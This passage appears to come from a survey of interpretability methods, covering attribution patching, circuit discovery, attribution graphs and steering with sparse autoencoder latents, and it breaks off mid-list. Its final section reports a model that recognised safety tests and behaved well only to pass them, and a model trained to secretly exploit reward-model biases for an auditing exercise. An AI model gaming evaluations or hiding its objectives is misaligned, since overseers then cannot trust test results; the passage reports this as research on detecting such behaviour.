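A language model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads has 256,000 combinations of head and position on a 50-token prompt, so patching them one at a time takes 256,000 runs for each pair of prompts. There are far more neurons than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore usually estimate every component's effect first, then patch only the components with the largest estimates.

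### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing the separate runs with a single calculation. Let m(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the prompt and model unchanged. If a changes by a small amount δ, then m changes by roughly δ times its slope at a. For a patch, δ is the difference between the activation's values on the two prompts:

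estimated effect = (a on the other prompt − a) · ∂m/∂a

Suppose a head's output is (1, 2) on one prompt and (3, 1) on the other, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The change is (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

Two forward passes provide the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass from the metric provides the gradient for every activation in the model. The remaining steps are multiplication and addition. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. Patching every head at every position in the 80-layer model would take 64,000 times as much.

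The estimate assumes that the patch is a small change. When Nanda compared it with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers, but badly for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. These can be patched exactly instead, because there are few enough whole layers.

### When the gradient is misleading

Suppose the output is max(0, a − 1) and a patch moves a from 0 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. If the patch instead moves a from 3 to 0, the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3, but the true change is −2.

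Attention often causes this failure. If a head chooses between two tokens and the gap between their scores is 8, the preferred token gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes to the gap barely affect that share. A patch that moves the gap to −1 cuts the token's share by 73 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.3 points.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, fixes this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. In the first example, it calculates the rise from 0 to 2 and multiplies it by the slope of everything that follows, which is 1. Correcting all heads together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

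AtP\* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which raises the average and makes the neuron less likely to be overlooked.

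On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the most important components in fewer runs than any rival method, and that AtP\* did even better. They measured how well the methods ranked components, not how accurately they estimated effects. An overestimate does little harm because exact patching will correct it, but a component with an estimate near zero won't be checked, so a large effect could be missed. To find out how large a missed effect could be, they patch random groups of the unchecked components.

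Another fix is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the two values. If *a* moves from 0 to 3, the slopes at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the size of the errors and tested a correction that accounts for how the slope changes. If the metric is a² and a moves from 1 to 2, the true change is 3, but the slope at 1 gives an estimate of 2. The correction adds the missing 1, calculated as ½ × 2 × 1², where 2 is the rate at which the slope changes. For max(0, a − 1), the slope and its rate of change are both 0 at a = 0, so the correction helps only if the researcher divides the move into several steps.

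The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
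| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

Every method makes large errors on the prompts about facts. Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts by replacing a token with a random one, which may change the activations much more than swapping one name for another. They left the last two cells empty because they considered integrated gradients too slow for an 8-billion-weight model. But by their own count, the five-step correction, which they did run, needs as many backward passes, so the difference in speed may be smaller than they suggest.

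The most useful finding is that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly any from the patched component itself. Corrections based only on the component's own curve made the estimates worse. Dividing the size of the one-step correction by the size of the original estimate helps identify which heads need correcting. On Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors over 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, the ratio flagged a head known to detect repeated names, which exact patching ranked 7th and attribution patching 27th.

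### Automated circuit discovery

A list of important heads doesn't show how they are connected. A connection, or edge, runs from one component's output to a later component's input, and GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 of them between its heads and MLPs. Researchers found the indirect-object circuit by working through these connections partly by hand.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC:

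1. Start with the whole network and choose a threshold, such as 0.02.
2. Begin at the output. For each edge that leads into it, replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, remove the edge permanently.
4. Do the same for each earlier component in turn, until the search reaches the input.

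ACDC measures the effect of each removal from the divergence left by earlier removals. For example, if the divergence is already 0.10 and cutting an edge raises it to 0.11, ACDC removes the edge and measures the next one from 0.11. The result can therefore depend on the order in which ACDC tries the edges, as it did in one test.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did badly on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms when the researchers replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered the circuit perfectly in at least one of them when they used zeros instead.

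ACDC needs a new run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching scores every edge from the same three passes, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it recovered known circuits better than ACDC and other methods on average.

Matching a known circuit isn't enough, because one missing edge can stop a circuit from working. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupted every edge outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On a task that required choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are", circuits found by edge attribution patching had none of the model's ability until they contained 1,000 edges. The task depends on the edge from the input to the first MLP,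 but the method had given that edge a low score.

Their version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, usually five. It avoided this mistake, and its scores correlated above 0.8 with those from exact patching on all six tasks they tried. Its circuits were as good as or better than the plain method's. On the indirect-object task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they scored edges by the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching passed 80%.

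### Circuits made of latents

An edge between two heads is hard to interpret if each head does several jobs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. Each activation then equals the sum of its active latents, a constant, and an error term for what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues treated each latent and error term as a component of the model, estimated their effects with integrated gradients, and kept those above a threshold.

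On four kinds of verb agreement, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because an error term counts as one component but can contain everything the SAE failed to explain. Removing the residual stream's error terms badly damaged the model. "Neuron" here also includes single positions in the residual stream and in layer outputs. Arora and colleagues got much smaller circuits by using the activations inside the MLPs.

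Readable circuits were also much less complete. To study subject-verb agreement in phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 components remained. In the resulting circuit, some latents detect whether the subject is singular, others detect the start of the inserted clause, and later ones promote the matching verb. But this circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

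The researchers had more success using a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. A researcher then read what activated each of the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each job, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Retraining after the removal raised it to 93.1%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't do this with neurons, because almost none of the neurons in the circuit were interpretable. The test used a very small model and a bias that the researchers knew about, although the method doesn't require knowing the bias in advance.

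### The MIB benchmark

These studies used different tasks and measures, so their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the methods on the same prompts and models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The main score is the average distance between the circuits' performance and the full model's, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits reach 90% of the model's performance at every size scores 0.1. The table shows selected results.

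| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

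EAP-IG was best on average, but on Llama it was no better overall than the plain method. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was too slow to run on enough examples, and that testing edges one at a time can't show what happens when many of them are missing.

The scores barely reflect the quality of circuits small enough to read. Each score is an average that weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for about 1% of it. A method could produce useless circuits at all those sizes and still score 0.01.

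In the variable track, each method has to find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. The researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, did best. Its accuracy for the position of the answer, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, was 76%, compared with 63% for choosing individual coordinates of the activation vector, 54% for choosing SAE latents and 43% for copying the whole vector.

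SAE latents were no better than single positions on most of the other variables either. This is surprising for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. But the method for choosing positions learns from labelled examples and can combine any number of them, so the result doesn't show that any single position is meaningful. Like the probing results, it suggests that an SAE is a poor tool for locating a variable the researcher can already label.

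Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits. Nonlinear maps gave large gains in locating variables, but Sutter and colleagues' results are a reason to treat those gains with caution, since a flexible map can itself do some of the computation attributed to the model.

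### How an attribution graph works

SAE latents describe the activation at one point in the model. An MLP layer separates each set of latents from the next, and gradients only approximate its effect. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs with components that are easier to trace.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

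predicted output of layer j = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

Here zᵢ lists the feature activations at layer i, and Wᵢⱼ holds the directions that those features write to at layer j. If a model passes the same information through five layers, one feature can represent it instead of five. The method then has seven steps:

1. Train the transcoder on activations from the model.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record its attention weights, the scales used by its normalisation steps, and its MLP outputs.
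3. Build a replacement model in which the transcoder stands in for the MLPs. Where its prediction differs from the recorded output, add the difference as an error node.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values, and calculate how much each feature, error node and input token contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
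6. Read what activates the remaining features, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
7. Change a group's activations in the original model, and check that later groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Freezing the attention weights makes the fourth step exact, because it leaves only multiplication and addition between one feature and the next. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5, a head gives its position 0.6 of the attention, and the fixed weights from that feature to a "Texas" feature multiply to 0.4. "Dallas" then contributes 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "Texas" feature's input. If everything else contributes 0.8, "Dallas" accounts for 60% of that input.

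But the calculation is exact only for the replacement model. The error nodes guarantee that this model gives the same output as the original on this prompt, so the matching output isn't evidence that the transcoder is right. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The seventh step matters because it tests the original model.

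### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas and capitals directly with Austin.

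In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital city. The "Texas" and capital-city features then activated features that promote "Austin". Another path went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features, it named other state capitals. When they replaced those features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The second test is more convincing because damaging a model can produce many wrong answers, whereas the two-step account predicts this specific one. The neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also had groups of neurons for "Texas" and for naming a capital, so the two-step account doesn't depend on transcoders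 or on one company's model.

This was one of the better cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They chose which cases to publish, and "satisfying" is their own judgement, so the figure isn't an accuracy rate. Still, someone who builds a graph for a new prompt should expect it to be unhelpful more often than not.

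Several of the limits they describe follow from the procedure. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why it attended to "Dallas". A path that starts at an error node has no explanation. The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because a feature that would have blocked it did not activate. Each graph covers one prompt, and the model may use other paths if the wording changes. The transcoder can also learn to predict an MLP's output through a different computation from the MLP's own, and interventions will reveal this only if someone tests the right features.

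### Open models and vision transformers

For about two months after the two papers appeared, outside researchers had no ready-made tools for repeating the method. Anthropic then supported the release of *circuit-tracer*, an open library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) that builds attribution graphs for models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders. Training the transcoder takes more compute than any other step, so these releases make the method practical for most researchers.

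In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) applied cross-layer transcoders to two CLIP vision transformers. They replaced the MLPs in some or all of the twelve layers and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. The table gives the larger-patch model's results on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

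| Layers replaced | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last two | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last five | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last nine | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All twelve | 80.9% | 68.9% |

The excellent scores in the CLS column come from tests where the original MLPs still process every patch of the image. When the transcoder processes the patches too, errors build up from layer to layer. Ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each, did slightly better in the hardest case, at 70.1%, so the cross-layer version doesn't improve accuracy. Its advantage is that it shows how much each earlier layer contributes.

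Chatzoudis and colleagues found that patch tokens drew mostly on features from the same layer, while the CLS token drew on features from many layers. They checked these scores by removing the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the last MLP's output, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers gave an accuracy of 80.6%. On COCO, another image dataset, removing the top layer lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so that result is a weak test of the scores. The scores also describe whole layers instead of individual features, and the transcoder doesn't model attention, so researchers can't use them to trace a classification back to a particular part of the image.

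## Changing a feature to test what it does

People usually describe a feature based on the text or images that activate it, but the description also implies how the feature affects the model's output. If a feature represents coffee, strengthening it should make the model write more about coffee, and removing it should make coffee less likely to come up. Changing a feature to alter the output is called steering. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes using steering to judge whether any method's explanations are correct.

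A success is good evidence for the description because the description predicted a specific change in the model's output. A failure is harder to interpret because the description may be wrong, the change to the latent may have been too weak or too strong, or the latent may detect coffee without making the model write about it.

### Removing, clamping and adding

Suppose x is a layer's activation vector, and a latent has activation z and a direction w of length 1. There are three common operations:

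| Operation | New activation vector |
|---|---|
| Remove the latent | x − zw |
| Clamp it to a fixed value c | x + (c − z)w |
| Add a multiple of its direction | x + smw |

Here m is the latent's highest activation on a set of reference texts, and s is a steering factor that the researcher chooses. If x = (3, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8), z = 2 and m = 10, removing the latent gives (1.8, −0.6). Clamping it to 10 adds 8w, which gives (7.8, 7.4). Adding its direction with s = 0.5 adds 5w, which gives (6, 5).

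Removing a latent has no effect where it is inactive, so removal can only test what the latent does on prompts that activate it. Clamping sets the latent to the same value at every token, while adding a constant to it keeps the differences between tokens.

All three formulas start from x rather than the SAE's reconstruction of it, so they keep whatever the SAE failed to capture. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) does this by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passes the edited reconstruction to the model without its error. Replacing x with its reconstruction can change the output even without an edit, so the edited run should be compared with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction.

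### Choosing a strength and ruling out side effects

Weak steering may do nothing, and very strong steering usually makes the model repeat itself. Researchers usually try several strengths on some prompts, choose the best, and measure its effect on different prompts, because reporting the best result on the same prompts would probably overstate the effect. Results at the other strengths are also worth reporting, because a description of the feature is more convincing if the effect grows steadily with strength.

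Strengths from different papers aren't comparable. Arad and colleagues multiply their factor by the highest activation of any latent on the prompt, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents to fixed values between 100 and 575.

Three controls help to separate the latent's effect from general disruption:

- **Random directions of equal length.** Suppose coffee appears in 5 of 100 normal completions and in 60 after steering. If random directions produce it in 6, the effect is specific to the latent. If they produce it in 40, most of the effect comes from disturbing the model. The directions of other latents are a harder control, since the model may respond to them more strongly than to random ones.
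- **Unrelated prompts.** A coffee latent shouldn't change the answer to a sum. The main test, however, needs prompts that leave room for the concept. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended ones, such as the start of a sentence about hopes for the next ten years.
- **Fluency.** Researchers often measure perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy that a separate model assigns to the text. High perplexity suggests garbled text. But endless repetition of one word can be quite predictable, so someone should read some of the output too.

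A test of steering's side effects also needs to measure its intended effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment with 29 features, in which steering factors between −5 and 5 hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test. The paper points out that the scores may have barely changed because the steering did very little.

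### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known demonstration of steering came from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. One latent responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the researchers increased this latent's activation, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. A summary of the research, *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, reports that at ten times the latent's highest recorded activation, the model identified itself as the bridge.

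This is much better evidence than a list of top-activating passages. Damage alone is very unlikely to make the model write about this particular bridge, so the latent's direction must be able to do it.

The demonstration doesn't show that the latent represents the bridge whenever it is active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's automated scoring rated the median text that activated the latent as irrelevant to the bridge. The critic compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". I think this objection is right about the label, though it doesn't undermine the demonstration. The demonstration also clamped the latent to ten times its maximum, an activation the model never produces by itself. To find out what the latent normally does, researchers would need to remove it from texts that activate it moderately and clamp it to values within its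 usual range.

### Features that detect and features that produce

A latent can detect a word without making the model write it. Arad and colleagues describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that activates on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model write "school school school". The latent seems to signal the current word, "primary", to later layers, which then predict what usually follows. By contrast, a latent in layer 22 activated on words unrelated to hair, but strengthening it by a well-chosen amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

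To separate the two roles, Arad and colleagues multiply a latent's direction by the model's unembedding table and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score comes from strengthening the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looking at the highest-ranked token from the list:

output score = (1 − r′/V)p′ − (1 − r/V)p

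Here p and r are that token's probability and rank before the change, p′ and r′ are the values after it, and V is the vocabulary size. If the probability rises from almost 0 to 0.8 and the token ends up near the top of the ranking, the score is about 0.8. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

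In samples of 100 latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late layers. Few latents scored highly on both. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both, so they may do intermediate work that neither score measures.

Keeping only latents with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the listed tokens, while keeping random groups of the same size made no difference. Some of this improvement comes from using the same list of tokens for both the output score and the measure of success.

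In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a more general reason for the gap. Researchers often find latents by checking which activations vary with a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Suppose a model's output depends on two activations, a and b, but b is 0 on every prompt. Then output = a and output = a + 5b fit the data equally well, but raising b by 1 would add 5 to the output under the second formula and change nothing under the first. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, researchers can't determine even the direction of an intervention's effect from correlations, probe weights and similar scores.

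A researcher with access to the weights can use the gradient to estimate the effect of changing a feature, as in attribution patching. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the latent that ranked first on a standard discovery score barely changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after their main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, in cases where removing a latent had an effect, predictions from the gradient were right about whether the output would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from probes.

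The probe figures are below 50%, probably because the probes often predicted no change. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no effect from removing a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. The gradient describes small changes, so strong steering still needs a direct test.

### Prompting and simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model, from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, they chose among 14 steering factors using five instructions and tested the best on five others. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

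score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score 0. An answer that mentions only the bridge and ignores the question therefore scores 0.

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543, and SAE latents scored 0.165. Even a simple difference in means scored higher than the SAEs, at 0.239. Its steering direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

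Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to choose the SAE latent that best detected each concept. With these latents, a text containing the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time, up from about 70%, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used many latents that don't produce their concepts. The table shows scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

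| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a twofold to threefold improvement, but much of the gain appears before any filtering. Selecting latents raised the score over their own unfiltered results by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents don't work, while the other methods' averages include every concept. It is fair to conclude that some SAE latents steer about as well as supervised directions, and that the output score helps find them.

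Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels. They matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches among latents that passed an output-score filter. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Dropping the filter made little difference, so a latent's activations can predict its effects if the label is good enough. But the tags are simple topics, and prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and doubt that it is much use in products.

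Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar result with four models, one of which AxBench had also used. SAEs did worse than methods that use the unembedding table to find a direction for each word, at least for simple concepts, and prompting kept the text more coherent. Combining several latents doesn't reliably help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more top-ranked latents didn't consistently improve results under any ranking method it tested. Replacing half of the top-ranked latents with random ones from slightly further down the list sometimes worked better.

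These comparisons matter most to someone who wants to control a model. Prompting's high score is no reason to stop using steering as a test, because prompting can't show what a latent does.

### Whether readable features steer better

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE's descriptions by how well a language model could use them to predict which texts activated the latents. For steering, they used AxBench's method on 100 latents per SAE.

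The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, which means that the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token, measured as −log p, changed when each latent was strengthened. If that token's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the measure falls from 1.61 to 0.51. They ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction. Average steering scores roughly doubled. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when selecting by output score. But they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, so the results may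 overstate how well the method works. Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, which can't show whether a well-described latent steers better than a badly described one in the same SAE. Their results therefore contradict Jørgensen and Hansen less than they seem to, but they are still a good reason to measure steering directly when choosing an SAE to steer with.

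Ronge and colleagues steered individual latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Some had the expected effect. For example, strengthening a coffee latent in layer 18 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. But a latent in layer 29 with the description "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", which confirmed that the description was wrong.

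Other results were harder to explain:

- A tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A latent for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8.
- A latent described as being about pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin at every strength they report.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples are weak evidence of how often steering fails. The soccer result may not be specific to the tennis latent, because a model nearly undecided between sports could switch after any small push. Steering in random directions would test this. Still, the examples support the paper's warning against relying on a description or a single successful demonstration when safety is at stake.

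### Changing features in vision models

Researchers have also used SAE latents to change what vision models do. Gu and colleagues cite work that reduced the number of imaginary objects in a model's descriptions, improved classification and controlled image generators. But an image classifier's output doesn't describe the changed feature. If strengthening a latent changes the answer from one bird species to another, the latent could represent the colour of the tail, its shape or something else that differs between the two species.

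This is why Gu and colleagues turn the altered activations back into an image. To keep the change local, they edit only the patches that account for at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four. They tested the images on four datasets with two vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Adding the images to the strongest and weakest examples improved a language model's accuracy at predicting the latent's activations by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where adding the images to the strongest examples alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%.

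Latents on the CLS token need an extra step, because the image decoder works only from patches. Gu and colleagues calculate how sensitive the CLS latent is to each patch latent:

sensitivity = g · w

Here g is the gradient of the CLS latent's activation with respect to the patch, and w is the patch latent's direction. With g = (1, 2) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 2.2. They multiply the sensitivity by the patch latent's activation, add up the absolute values of these products over the important patches, and keep the latents with the highest totals. They then move the patches along a combination of those latents' directions, weighted by sensitivity.

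They report that this changes the CLS latent more consistently, and the image more stably, than following the gradient directly. It also shows which simpler patterns support a latent for something more abstract. However, it only tests what activates the CLS latent. To find out what the latent does, a researcher still has to change the latent itself and see whether the classification changes.

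## Using the methods on frontier models

Anthropic has used steering to find out whether it could trust its own safety tests. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour was unexpectedly 0%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is in a test), the rate rose to about 8%.

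The 0% was therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. The 8% isn't the true rate either, because the steering only partly solved the problem, and steering strongly enough in any direction can make a model behave worse. The result was still useful, and in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites it as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

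### Looking for a planted objective

Nobody knows the right answer in a real audit, so Anthropic also trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and in 2025 teams of auditors tried to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's two stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, rather than just notice a single biased behaviour such as adding chocolate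 to an omelette.

AI agents later acted as the auditors. They could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by making it possible to search for incriminating text, which is little help when a model did not learn a dangerous behaviour from such text.

### Turning activations into sentences

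With an SAE, someone still has to work out what the latents mean. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training has five steps:

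1. Record activations from one layer of the original model on a large body of text, and scale each activation to length 1.
2. Have another model, here Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text that led to each activation. Fine-tune the verbaliser to turn activations into these summaries, and the reconstructor to turn the summaries into activations.
3. Give the verbaliser an activation h in place of a token's embedding, and let it write a description z.
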